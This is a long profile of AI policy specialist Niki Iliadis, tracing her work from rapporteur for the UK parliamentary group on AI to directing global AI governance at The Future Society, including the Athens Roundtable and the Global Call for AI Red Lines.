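# Niki Iliadis: career path to director of global AI governance at The Future Society

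## Education, first posts and the UK parliamentary group on AI

Niki Iliadis is an AI policy specialist who directs global AI governance at The Future Society (TFS), an independent nonprofit think tank. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded TFS in 2014 and first housed it at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to the Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *Nicolas Miailhe*. Before joining TFS, Iliadis worked for a London think tank, where she ran the day-to-day business of a group of British parliamentarians interested in AI.

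Iliadis holds a BSc in political science from the University of California, Berkeley, and an MSc in public management from the London School of Economics. Her staff page at The Future Society and a shorter profile from the Federation of American Scientists, both titled *Niki Iliadis*, list the two degrees without giving years.

*Niki Iliadis*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy site, lists four other employers. Iliadis worked for the US Embassy on diplomacy between the United States and Greece, and for Strategy International on geopolitical research. At the Centre for Public Impact she worked on the gap between policies and their implementation, and at IEEE SA, which writes technical standards, on how to measure the organisation's impact. The profile gives no dates, job titles or order. The embassy work may well have been a step towards the parliamentary job, but some of the four roles could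 equally have come between that job and TFS. Iliadis does not appear to have given a published interview about why she moved into AI policy.

### An informal group with a paid secretariat

MPs and members of the House of Lords form all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) around shared interests, from Japan to assistive technology. These groups differ from select committees, which are official bodies that Parliament appoints to examine a subject. APPGs have no official status within Parliament, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* (2024) notes. They also have no formal powers, though mySociety's *Who funds them* describes them as potentially influential places for discussion.

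The All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI (APPG AI) began in January 2017. Its first co-chairs were Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, and its other officers included the Bishop of Oxford as treasurer. The group's brochure, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists Lord Clement-Jones as still co-chair in June 2026, with the Labour MP Allison Gardner. It also describes the group as Parliament's only "permanent, authoritative voice" on AI. That description is generous, since the group has no official status and the House of Lords had its own select committee on AI in 2017.

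However, the two bodies were closely linked. Lord Clement-Jones chaired the Lords committee and co-chaired the APPG. In October 2017, the APPG's secretariat offered the informal group's reports as evidence to the committee's official inquiry, in the Big Innovation Centre's *Written Evidence Submitted to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2017).

The group's secretariat is the Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank. Birgitte Andersen, an economist at Birkbeck, University of London, co-founded the Centre and runs it, according to its *Leadership and Advisors*. Parliamentarians chair the meetings, while the Centre delivers the programme, produces the publications, handles outreach and looks after partners. An advisory board of people from companies, universities and other organisations gives feedback and helps the parliamentary officers shape the group's strategy, according to the Centre's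 *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*. The board met four times in 2017, and the 2026 programme also has four meetings.

Outside organisations fund all this by paying the Centre, not the group. The first register entry, from January 2017, lists Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, PwC, the law firm Olswang and Oxford University. By January 2020, thirteen organisations were paying, including Microsoft and Oracle.

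### One evidence session, from invitation to report

The group mainly holds evidence meetings, at which invited speakers address parliamentarians and an audience in a committee room. The sixth, on 16 October 2017, is a useful example because most of its records survive.

*All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI*, a flyer APPG AI issued in September 2017, gave one email address for anyone who wanted to give evidence, join the advisory board or attend. It listed the meeting's date, time (5:30 to 7:00 on a Monday evening) and subject (inequality, education, skills and jobs), but gave no criteria for choosing among the people who wrote in.

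Eight witnesses spoke to an audience that the secretariat put at 131, and another eight submissions came in writing. The academics were Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at Sussex, and Peter McOwan, a computer scientist at Queen Mary. Shamus Rae came from KPMG and John Hawksworth from PwC. The other four were the technology writers Azeem Azhar and Calum Chace, Laura James of the think tank Doteveryone, and Olly Buston of the think tank Future Advocacy. Chace mentioned having five minutes. If the others had the same, the speeches took 40 of the 90 minutes, which left up to 50 for questions.

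The resulting report, APPG AI's *Inequality, Education, Skills, and Jobs* (2017), reproduces much of what they said. Chace thought it highly likely that more than half the population would be unemployable within 30 years. Hawksworth presented PwC's estimates that AI would add 10% to the UK economy by 2030 and that 30% of jobs were at risk of automation. Buston previewed a study, due out the next day, of how the risk varied by parliamentary constituency. The share of jobs at high risk by the early 2030s ranged from 22% to 39%, and was highest in the former industrial areas of the Midlands and the North.

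James argued instead that AI's effect on inequality depends on how people use it, and that the practical problem was that public bodies were bad at negotiating data contracts with technology companies. James suggested negotiating these contracts centrally, and cited the compliance failures in the Royal Free Hospital's agreement with Google DeepMind.

Iliadis's name appears on the report's second page, next to Andersen's, with the title "APPG AI Rapporteur". A rapporteur writes up what is said at a meeting. The copy on the Centre's website is dated 1 December 2017, a little over six weeks after the session. By its own description, the report is a summary rather than research, so it repeats the witnesses' forecasts more or less as they gave them. It ends with a page of action points.

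Those action points show that Boden's evidence influenced the group. They include three proposals Boden had made at the meeting: that schools should introduce children to neural networks, databases and probability, that schoolteachers needed special diplomas, and that specialist courses in data management should be widely available. All three reappear, some almost word for word, in the summary of the year's work that APPG AI (2017) produced that December. By then the secretariat had linked the diplomas to the National Centre for Computing Education and the data courses to the National Retraining Scheme.

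Proposals about money were much less successful. Azhar wanted firms to provide training and emotional support to workers they laid off. Hawksworth wanted a stronger welfare safety net, and Buston wanted research into alternative income and tax models. All that remained of these proposals in the action points was a line about drafting policy to protect the most vulnerable. The December summary has no section on inequality, and the closest it comes is a call for reliable broadband and other infrastructure in every region.

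It would be useful to know who made that cut. Iliadis compiled the evidence, but the December document names no rapporteur, and the officers and the advisory board both had a say in the group's direction. Its main recommendation was that the government appoint a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, who would answer for six areas: data, infrastructure, skills, innovation and entrepreneurship, trade, and accountability. The group had by then held 15 events, seven of them evidence meetings, with 1,309 participants in total. (That figure comes from RSVPs, so actual attendance was probably lower.)

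Iliadis's TFS biography credits the initiative with informing and influencing national policy decisions. It is easy to accept that the initiative informed them, but its influence is harder to establish, at least from the skills proposals, because several of them added to schemes the government was already working on.

### What the sponsors got

Arrangements like this one have hurt the reputation of APPGs. openDemocracy reported in *Weapons makers and private firms donate £13m to get exclusive access* that private firms had given APPGs £13 million in four years, more than half of the groups' funding. It described the groups as a largely unregulated "back door" for lobbying, with big technology companies among the funders. The worry is that a firm that pays for the secretariat gets regular, friendly contact with legislators that others don't.

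APPG AI fits the pattern fairly well. At its first evidence meeting, in March 2017, three of the five speakers came from organisations on its list of supporters (Oxford University, PwC and EDF Energy). At the October session, two of the eight did (KPMG and PwC). The register entry for January 2024 lists seven payers, six of which have someone on the advisory board shown on the Centre's website. A price list from APPG AI (2023) also offered members priority booking for evidence meetings for a smaller sum, £250 a year.

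The Big Innovation Centre responds that it has always followed anti-lobbying and transparency guidelines, and that the group's reports, events calendar and membership lists are public. A Leader of the House of Commons defended APPGs more generally, telling an MP that they help many organisations and individuals reach the political system who might otherwise be shut out (the reply is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Leader of the House*). That is true of some people at the October session, where a small organisation like Future Advocacy got the same platform as KPMG.

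The rules for all-party parliamentary groups cover membership, meetings and the registration of benefits, and Parliament tightened them in 2023, according to *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*, a King's College London guide for researchers. Because benefits must be registered, anyone can look up who paid for APPG AI. But the rules do not stop a company from funding a group's secretariat and also advising the group, and the January 2024 register entry postdates the reform.

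Sponsors' access to the group is much better documented than any influence over it, and the October session gives some reason to doubt that their money shaped its conclusions. The proposals that lasted came from Boden, whose university was not a supporter, while the safety net that PwC's economist asked for was not taken forward. This is only one session, though, and a sponsor could also influence the group's choice of subjects.

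### Iliadis's job at the Big Innovation Centre

APPG AI's *What is AI?* (2017), the report on the group's first meeting, lists Iliadis as rapporteur and gives her job title as Business Intelligence Researcher. She had the same job title that October in APPG AI's *Markets and AI-Enabled Business Models* (2017), and was rapporteur again for APPG AI's *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI* (2017).

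She had become Innovation and Policy Manager by the time of a press pack from Policy Connect (2019), another think tank that works with parliamentarians. The pack lists her among ten participants in a roundtable on self-driving cars, part of an inquiry by the separate APPG on Data Analytics. The inquiry later recommended, among other things, a visible marker so that pedestrians could recognise an autonomous vehicle. The pack does not link recommendations to individual participants.

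The fullest account of the job is an undated biography, femtech.health's *Niki Iliadis*. It lists her as Innovation and Policy Foresight Manager, responsible for delivering and coordinating all of the Centre's parliamentary groups. In September 2018 there were two, on AI and on blockchain, according to the Big Innovation Centre's leaflet *APPG AI Secretariat* (2018). For the AI group, she did the background research, compiled the evidence, and turned the findings into research and events meant to inform parliamentarians. The biography does not mention raising money from sponsors, although the secretariat as a whole had to manage relationships with them.

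The biographies credit her with different levels of responsibility for the APPG on AI. The femtech.health page states that she "personally leads" it, TFS describes her as managing it, and the Federation of American Scientists describes her as having led its delivery. The last is probably the most accurate, because parliamentarians led the group, Andersen led the secretariat, and Iliadis ran the programme according to what the chairs, officers and advisers wanted. The position was still unusual for someone in a first or second policy job, since she heard from most of the people in Britain with a view on AI policy and decided how to summarise what they said.

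The 2018 leaflet advertises an "AI Global Governance Commission", which was supposed to deliver a global convention on AI. It lists Iliadis's colleague Gosia Loj as the commission's lead and does not mention Iliadis in that section, so it is not evidence that her later international work began at the Centre.

It is unclear when Iliadis left. The group met online on 8 June 2020 to discuss regulating face and emotion recognition, the subject of APPG AI's *Face and Emotion Recognition Technologies* (2020). The Big Innovation Centre named Désirée Remmert as the rapporteur for that meeting.

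## From senior researcher to director of AI and the rule of law

Iliadis was still at the Big Innovation Centre in 2019. She moved to The Future Society (TFS) after that year and was a director at TFS by November 2022. She had probably joined by early 2022. Her staff page links to 25 TFS announcements and publications, and the oldest is the launch of an online course that opened in March 2022. This is fairly weak evidence, because TFS does not explain how it chose the items.

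Her first known title was Senior AI Policy Researcher. The Federation of American Scientists' undated profile, *Niki Iliadis*, describes the job as supporting national AI policies and global governance initiatives. It lists her research interests as AI's impact on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, AI's implications for children, and "agile" ways of governing AI adoption.

Co-founder Nicolas Miailhe was president of TFS in this period. His speaker profile on the OECD's events site divides the think tank's work into global governance of AI, responsible AI for development, and AI and the rule of law. Iliadis later worked in all three. TFS already had considerable experience convening people before she joined. It lists among its early projects a seven-month public consultation on governing AI and a roundtable at the World Government Summit that drew more than 90 experts.

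### Rwanda's AI policy

TFS's best documented national policy work is in Rwanda. The country's Ministry of ICT and Innovation (MINICT) and its utilities regulator developed a national AI policy with support from the German programme GIZ FAIR Forward, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda, and TFS, according to MINICT's *Artificial Intelligence Background*. The cabinet approved the policy on 20 April 2023, according to Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*.

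MINICT's *The National Artificial Intelligence Policy for the Republic of Rwanda* (2023) is a roadmap that builds on existing plans such as Vision 2050 and the Smart Rwanda Master Plan. It aims to make Rwanda a leading African innovation hub and the continent's centre of excellence in AI, while managing the risks.

TFS says it supported the drafting, so it is unclear how much of the text it wrote. Iliadis's role is even less clear. Her Federation of American Scientists profile mentions national AI policies without naming a country, but her staff page links to the announcement about Rwanda, so she probably worked on that country's policy. She had been a director for at least five months when the cabinet approved it, but she may well have done any drafting earlier, as a senior researcher.

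Little of the policy's funding was secured at the start. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reported that the policy needed $76.5 million over five years, of which at least $1.2 million, or under 2%, was already funded or budgeted. But the government kept building on it. *Govt to set up national artificial intelligence agency*, also in The New Times, reported that on 8 June 2026 the cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, the country's first institution devoted to AI. The approval is good evidence that the policy lasted, though it doesn't show that TFS's part of the drafting mattered.

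### An online course for judges, and a seat on an expert group

The course on AI and the rule of law that opened in March 2022 was a joint project of UNESCO and TFS. The International Association of Universities' *Unesco MOOC Artificial Intelligence and The Rule of Law* describes it as a six-module introduction for "judicial operators", meaning judges and others who work in the justice system. The National Judicial College, the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br and IEEE SA, one of Iliadis's former employers, supported it.

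The course covers how courts can use AI in their administrative work and how AI affects human rights and the administration of justice. Its 20 speakers include sitting judges from supreme courts and human rights courts. IndiaAI, an Indian government site, mentions examples from India, Brazil, Senegal and Kenya. According to UNESCO's leaflet, *MOOC on Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2022), the course would be offered in seven languages and would not cover AI's impact on substantive law or whether legal doctrine has to change in response.

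More than 4,400 people from over 140 countries registered for the pilot phase of the free online course. That is wide reach for a specialised subject, but many people who sign up for such courses never finish them. Iliadis's staff page links to the launch and the pilot results, but none of her biographies lists the course among her duties.

She was also appointed as an expert to the working group on innovation and commercialisation at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. The appointment is undated, and her biographies do not describe her work in the group. TFS was already well represented in the partnership through Miailhe, who represented civil society on its steering committee and co-led its committee on climate action and biodiversity. In 2024 the partnership's members joined with the OECD in a single arrangement of 44 countries, which the OECD team describes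 in *More partnerships, more insights, better tools* (2025).

### How the Athens Roundtable works

Iliadis's next known title was Director of AI and the Rule of Law. The OECD's profile, *Niki Iliadis*, lists the Athens Roundtable and TFS's policy engagement in the United States as her responsibilities in that job. The title appears in the November 2022 programme for the Roundtable's fourth edition (The Athens Roundtable, 2022). She sat on a four-person leadership committee with Miailhe, Nicolas Economou of TFS, and Mantalena Kaili, executive director of the European Law Observatory on New Technologies (ELONtech). The agenda does not list her as a speaker. She had also organised other people's contributions in her work for the parliamentary group.

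TFS and ELONtech founded the Roundtable in 2019 under the auspices of the Greek presidency. The first edition, in Athens on 21 and 22 September 2019, was small and fairly technical. About 80 participants debated how to make sure that AI tools in legal settings work as intended and that their operators are competent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trustworthiness of AI in Law Debated at International Roundtable* (2019). The Jain Family Institute, which sent two people, adds in *AI and the rule of law* that participants looked for common ground among existing ethical principles and discussed how to educate the legal profession about AI.

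The next two editions brought in bigger institutions. UNESCO, the National Judicial College and the European Parliament's science and technology panel (STOA) co-hosted the second, according to the Jain Family Institute's *JFI co-hosts international roundtable on AI governance with UNESCO, Future Society*. STOA (2021) reports that its chair, Eva Kaili, used the event to call for a European legal framework for AI similar to the EU's data protection regulation, and for agreed metrics for ethical AI. The third ran over two half-days on 6 and 7 December 2021, and ILSA's *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2021) advertised it as a chance to hear directly from policymakers and regulators.

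Much of the practical work happens between conferences, in working groups of partner institutions. According to the 2022 programme, these groups produced the UNESCO course and a manifesto on enforcing the law in the age of AI, and were still working on AI benchmarks that different institutions could share. Speakers then discuss the results at the conference. In 2022, a UNESCO official and judges from Brazil and Tanzania discussed the lessons of the course, and an official from the European Commission and a member of the US Federal Trade Commission discussed the manifesto.

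TFS also writes up each conference. Its *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) gives the fullest description of the process, covering the seventh edition. Months of research and coalition-building shaped the agenda, panels ran in the morning and closed-door sessions in the afternoon, and a report then drew together the takeaways and recommendations. The organisers argue for this approach in an OECD article, *Facing the stakes of AI together* (2025), saying that people from government, industry, civil society and academia don't always get to speak with each other, and that policy benefits when they do.

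This seems right, but the status of the recommendations is uncertain. TFS says the eight from the fifth edition "emerged from discussions", which suggests that its staff distilled them rather than that the participants adopted them. If so, the person running the Roundtable has much the same discretion as a rapporteur, but summarises more senior speakers.

### Brussels, Washington and Paris

The fourth edition took place on 1 and 2 December 2022, from 4:00 to 8:00 p.m. Brussels time each day. People could attend the first day in person at the European Parliament, while the second was entirely online. The agenda had six panels, four "fireside chats" and a series of keynotes. The first panel, on making the EU's AI Act enforceable, had 55 minutes for six speakers, or about nine minutes each without questions. They could state their positions in that time but hardly negotiate a recommendation,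 so the recommendations were presumably drafted elsewhere.

As with the parliamentary group, organisations that backed the event also spoke at it. Amazon Web Services co-hosted it and had two speakers. Cravath, a law firm that also co-hosted, had a partner on the AI Act panel. Two of the three people in the conversation about US regulation came from Debevoise & Plimpton, another supporter. The programme discloses all of these roles. The European Parliament, UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe were also co-hosts, so companies were far from the only influence.

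OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before the fourth edition opened and too late to affect the agenda. The organisers had already planned a panel discussion, with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, on how laws should treat general-purpose AI. The agenda also covered many other topics, including autonomous weapons, surveillance and compliance.

A year later, the fifth Athens Roundtable focused on the risks of generative AI and of foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. It met at George Washington University on 30 November and 1 December 2023. *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2023), from the Institute for International Science and Technology Policy, a co-host, described a "seismic shift" since the previous meeting and listed safety, security and the growing power of large technology companies among its concerns. The press release,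 Newswire's *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington* (2023), lists no technology company among the co-hosts.

Iliadis's first public writing on the Roundtable was "Bridging the gap in AI governance and the rule of law", which the OECD's AI site published on 26 October 2023, five weeks before the Washington meeting. The article opens with the question of how AI developments will affect political, judicial and legislative action, a broader subject than the Roundtable's first edition, which focused on AI tools in legal practice. The biographies describe her approach as turning policy ideas into actionable recommendations and "leveraging the power of convenings to promote coordination".

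The only US legislator on the 2022 agenda was the Republican senator Mike Rounds, in a recording. When the roundtable moved to Washington, five members of Congress spoke, according to GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023). All five were Democrats, and they stressed the need for bipartisan cooperation.

Some of them already had proposals under way. Senator Brian Schatz had introduced legislation to label AI-generated content and to empower a federal commission to work out how to regulate AI. Senator Amy Klobuchar was working with two Republicans and another Democrat on a ban on deceptive AI-generated content in federal elections. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that Congress had failed to act on social media and had allowed monopolies to form. The conference therefore gave a platform to bills that already existed.

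TFS published its eight recommendations from the meeting as "Towards Effective Governance of Foundation Models and Generative AI". It had presented "takeaways" from the Brussels edition, with a focus on implementing and enforcing AI governance.

The sixth edition took place on 9 December 2024 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. In *A collective effort for accountability in AI governance*, Iliadis (2024) invited the public to watch the full day of discussions by livestream. Infocom (2024), a Greek technology publication, reported that the theme was international coordination on accountability and that the partners included UNESCO, Sciences Po and France's AI summit. Greece's digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, argued there that very few centres held too much of the world's information and algorithms, and called for an open-source European language model that did not depend on third parties.

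The organizers seem to have chosen the cities deliberately. The Roundtable was held in Brussels while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, in Washington soon after President Biden's executive order on AI, and in Paris shortly before France's 2025 AI summit. The 2023 press release mentions a need to act on "policy windows", and moving the conference is a sensible way to do that. It also makes the Roundtable's own effect hard to isolate, because governments in each place were already working on AI policy.

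### Policy work in the United States

The other half of Iliadis's job was more conventional policy work. In 2023 TFS answered two federal consultations, which her staff page summarises. One, from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked how to hold AI systems accountable. TFS recommended scrutinising general-purpose systems during design and development, with third-party audits, tools for affected people to contest outcomes, and rules that apply across sectors.

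When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked what the national priorities for AI should be, TFS proposed security standards, frameworks for measurement and evaluation, and an industry-wide code of conduct. It later joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on ways to measure whether AI is trustworthy.

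Iliadis was responsible for US engagement, so she can fairly be credited with overseeing this work, though not with writing the responses. The Roundtable probably helped, because it gave TFS a link to OSTP and NIST before TFS answered the OSTP consultation or joined the consortium. Alondra Nelson of OSTP was due to give a keynote at the 2022 edition, and Elham Tabassi of NIST was on its measurement panel. The summaries do not show whether either agency adopted anything TFS proposed.

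### Nicolas Moës

Nicolas Moës, a director-level colleague of Iliadis in 2022, later became executive director, responsible for management, strategy and relations with outside groups, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nicolas Moës*. Moës is an economist who had worked on EU technology policy at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. The OECD's profile, *Nicolas Moës*, lists his earlier posts at TFS as head of operations and EU AI policy, and director for European AI governance.

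Moës has a more legislative background than Miailhe, whose profile consists largely of seats on international expert groups. He worked on drafting the EU AI Act and on how to enforce it. Until 2024 he represented Belgium on the international and European committees that write technical standards for AI, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nick Moës*.

TFS's interest in binding limits on AI predates this change of leader. The fourth Roundtable, held while Miailhe was president and Iliadis was on the committee, was largely about enforcement. The questions for the panel that Moës moderated there included the "red lines" in the AI Act, almost three years before TFS helped to launch a global campaign on the subject.

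## Directing global AI governance: safety institutes, red lines and incidents

By September 2025 Iliadis was TFS's director of global AI governance, her third known title there. It is unclear when she took that title, and her OECD profile, *Niki Iliadis*, still lists the older one, Director of AI and the Rule of Law.

Her job changed along with her title. Her staff page, *Niki Iliadis*, now describes a portfolio on international AI governance that covers the Roundtable and engagement with intergovernmental organisations such as the OECD, the UN and UNESCO. She therefore kept the conference, but work with these organisations replaced her US policy work. She probably still holds the post in December 2026, though the latest evidence is the staff page, which still listed her on 20 August.

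The staff page links to most of the TFS publications discussed below as "related resources" but doesn't name their authors, so it's safest to treat them as products of the portfolio she leads. Several colleagues work on the same subjects. Anoush Rima Tatevossian, a senior associate for stakeholder engagement, leads events and community-building after more than a decade in the UN system, according to the OECD's *Anoush Rima Tatevossian*. Another staff page, *Su Cizem*, links to The Future Society's work on red lines. George Gor co-wrote a policy brief with Kofi Yeboah of Mozilla on how buyers of AI-enabled weapons in Africa can test suppliers' claims.

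### Safety institutes and a survey

AI safety institutes are mostly government bodies that study and test advanced AI models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, governments launched a network to connect them. Before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco, TFS published "Weaving a Safety Net", a report on how to structure the network and fit it in with other bodies that govern AI. TFS reviewed the commitments governments had made and how the institutes were already working together. *Safer together*, an article about the report on the OECD's AI site, asks whether a collaborative body can effectively govern a technology so important to national security and competitiveness.

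That doubt was reasonable. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Measurement falls well short of governance, but it is still useful for TFS's later work, because a ban on a dangerous capability needs someone who can test for it.

TFS also asked 44 civil society organisations, including research institutes, think tanks and advocacy groups, to rank ten possible mechanisms for governing AI. Red lines, which are specific bans on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit, seem to have ranked well. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, another article on the OECD's site, cites a civil society poll, probably this one, that prioritised "clear and enforceable red lines for advanced AI". It also cites the public consultation for France's 2025 AI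 summit, which TFS ran with 10,000 citizens and more than 200 experts.

The survey is decent evidence of what organisations in the field wanted. It had 44 respondents, most of whom presumably already favoured regulation, so it is weak evidence of wider opinion and no evidence of what governments would accept.

### What a red line is

TFS then published a three-part explainer on what red lines are, which ones already exist and how governments could set global ones. The OECD article summarises all three parts.

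The explainer's main distinction is between red lines on use and red lines on behaviour. A red line on use restricts people. For example, a government could forbid anyone to use AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, even though the technology can do it. A red line on behaviour restricts the design of the system, which must refuse to cross the line even while carrying out a legitimate task. For example, an AI agent whose owner asks it to keep a house secure must never track the neighbours' movements.

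Behavioural red lines need precise definitions, or nobody can test for violations. The proposed method is to identify conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that definitely isn't, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This should work fairly well for self-replication, because copying a system is an identifiable action. It is much harder for "power-seeking", since an AI system might gather computing resources for a harmless goal chosen by its user.

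Some red lines already exist. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses, including public social scoring. In 2021, all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation that calls for prohibiting social scoring and mass surveillance. At Seoul, 20 technology organisations signed voluntary safety commitments. These measures are mostly regional or voluntary, and the explainer argues for a global agreement, perhaps a framework convention, alongside softer norms and deals between individual countries.

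### The Global Call

On 22 September 2025, TFS and its partners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines to coincide with the UN General Assembly in New York. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, and to have them in operation with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

TFS led the initiative with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, lists Iliadis and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, as lead organisers, and Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, as an organiser. This listing is the clearest personal credit in the record of Iliadis's time at TFS.

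The Call launched with more than 200 prominent signatories and more than 70 organisations (more than 50, according to the OECD article from about the same time). By 30 July 2026 the website listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese AI developer Z.ai, Nicolas Miailhe, and Lord Clement-Jones, who co-chaired the parliamentary group when Iliadis was its rapporteur.

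Several senior people at AI companies signed the Call as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The heads of those companies, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had backed an earlier statement on AI risk but did not sign this one, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. A crucial difference, according to eWeek, is that the Call asks for binding rules.

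The Call does not specify which lines governments should draw. Its website gives examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but states that the campaign doesn't endorse any of them. Gizmodo mocked this in *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. The criticism is partly fair. Leaving the lines open must have made it easier to collect signatures from people who would disagree about the details, but it also means that 300 names are not evidence of support for any one prohibition.

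### "With teeth"

At the launch briefing, Iliadis told reporters that the world would need more than "voluntary pledges" in the long term, according to Field and Welle (2025) in The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*. She said that responsible scaling policies, a company's own rules on which safeguards it must have before it builds or releases more capable models, "fall short for real enforcement". She argued that an independent global institution "with teeth" should eventually define, monitor and enforce the red lines.

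Her point about company policies concerns who enforces them, since some are strict on paper. One OpenAI rule, quoted on the campaign's website, would halt development of models above a critical level of cyber-offensive capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI wrote the rule and would decide when it applies.

The website's plan for enforcement is more modest than a single institution with strong powers, because it leaves most enforcement to national governments. A treaty would harmonise the rules, and national governments would license advanced systems, require audits and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance. A government that wants to protect its own AI companies could decline to enforce the rules.

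### Would red lines stop innovation?

During the same UN week, Iliadis appeared on a panel with Segerie and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. She raised the most common objection herself, asking whether red lines would "stop innovation". The panel was part of AI Safety Connect, an event series that Miailhe started with Cyrus Hodes, another co-founder of TFS.

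Aguirre replied that unregulated AI development isn't the same as progress, and that people can choose a safer path, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. He cited nuclear technology as a precedent, because countries cooperated to prevent the worst outcomes. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and the founder of CHAI, similarly argued at the launch briefing that a country can have AI for economic development, such as medical diagnosis, without building artificial general intelligence (AGI) that nobody knows how to control.

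These replies work well for red lines on use. A ban on social scoring, for example, leaves nearly all of the industry unaffected. The replies work less well for behavioural lines, because *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* would require developers to show in advance, with high confidence, that a system will not cross the line. For systems built on today's large language models, the article concludes that "probably they cannot".

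It gives two reasons. First, nobody understands how these models work internally well enough to make a confident quantitative statement about what they will do. Second, even if someone managed the analysis, it would probably show that the system does cross the line, because the models learn by imitating people, and an accurate imitation isn't necessarily safe. Testing doesn't solve the problem, even if it finds a low average error rate, because attackers deliberately search for the rare prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

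Taken literally, this standard could keep many current models off the market. The article more or less accepts this, arguing that developers who cannot meet the standard should redesign their systems, just as a nuclear operator must demonstrate a tiny probability of failure before starting a reactor. Russell told reporters that companies could comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe. That may well be the right policy, but it would stop some innovation, and the case for it depends on how large the danger is. A regulator could also accept weaker evidence, such as independent test results, but would then be less sure that a model is safe.

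### Closed doors in London

About 140 people attended the seventh Athens Roundtable at the Royal United Services Institute in London on 4 December 2025. The OECD and UNESCO were partners. The event opened with a reception at the House of Lords, and Lord Clement-Jones was one of the speakers.

In the afternoon, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in private. They included staff of frontier AI companies, national safety institutes and multilateral organisations. The session followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. TFS transcribed and anonymised the discussion and analysed it using the software platform deliberAIde. The resulting paper, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), reports that the proposals gathered notable support but not full consensus.

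The participants named seven areas of unacceptable risk:

- large-scale manipulation and harm to children
- loss of control over AI systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

Some of the proposed red lines are clear, such as those requiring that no AI system be able to launch a nuclear weapon autonomously and that no advanced public system be able to generate child sexual abuse material. Others are harder to define. One would keep a system off the market if it could shift beliefs, or make users romantically attached to it, on a scale that threatened many users' autonomy. Participants suggested measuring this with studies that compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone, but they doubted that anyone could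 prove that a particular system caused a particular psychological harm.

On loss of control, participants proposed banning systems that update their own internal parameters in real time, so that capabilities could not grow faster than people could monitor them. They also noted that companies were already using AI to improve AI. Self-improvement is continuous, so any threshold will look somewhat arbitrary.

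The session moved away from the strategy of the Call, in which the campaign had asked ten weeks earlier for an international agreement by the end of 2026. Participants in London broadly agreed that waiting for an ambitious treaty was a mistake and that gradual steps were more practical, such as writing red lines into public procurement, financing arrangements and sector-specific rules. They also wanted regulators to measure whether companies keep to their existing safety policies. This is a sensible use of the policies Iliadis had criticised, because it adds the outside enforcement they lack.

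One proposal would provide enforcement without a global institution. Governments would set acceptable levels of risk and license independent organisations to certify models against them, and a company that failed certification could lose its licence to operate. The report bases the idea on UL Solutions, which certifies product safety. But certifiers that compete for customers have an incentive to be lenient, so the scheme would depend heavily on how strictly governments supervised them.

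The campaign later held more workshops in Singapore, Delhi and Paris. According to its website, the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at every one. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it sounds, because the same campaign convened the workshops and most of the six areas were already among the dangers the Call had warned about.

### Incidents and crises

The other closed session in London was about AI incidents, cases in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. In November 2025 TFS had helped run an expert workshop on the subject with the OECD, which monitors and classifies incidents. According to TFS's report on the London event, participants asked for common reporting frameworks, secure ways to share information, early warning protocols and policies for preventing major accidents.

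A separate TFS explainer covers AI crises and how an international framework could stop hazards from escalating into them. TFS has since proposed a distributed infrastructure for governments, multilateral bodies and AI companies to jointly detect and respond to incidents across borders. It has also urged Canada to lead on preparing for AI emergencies.

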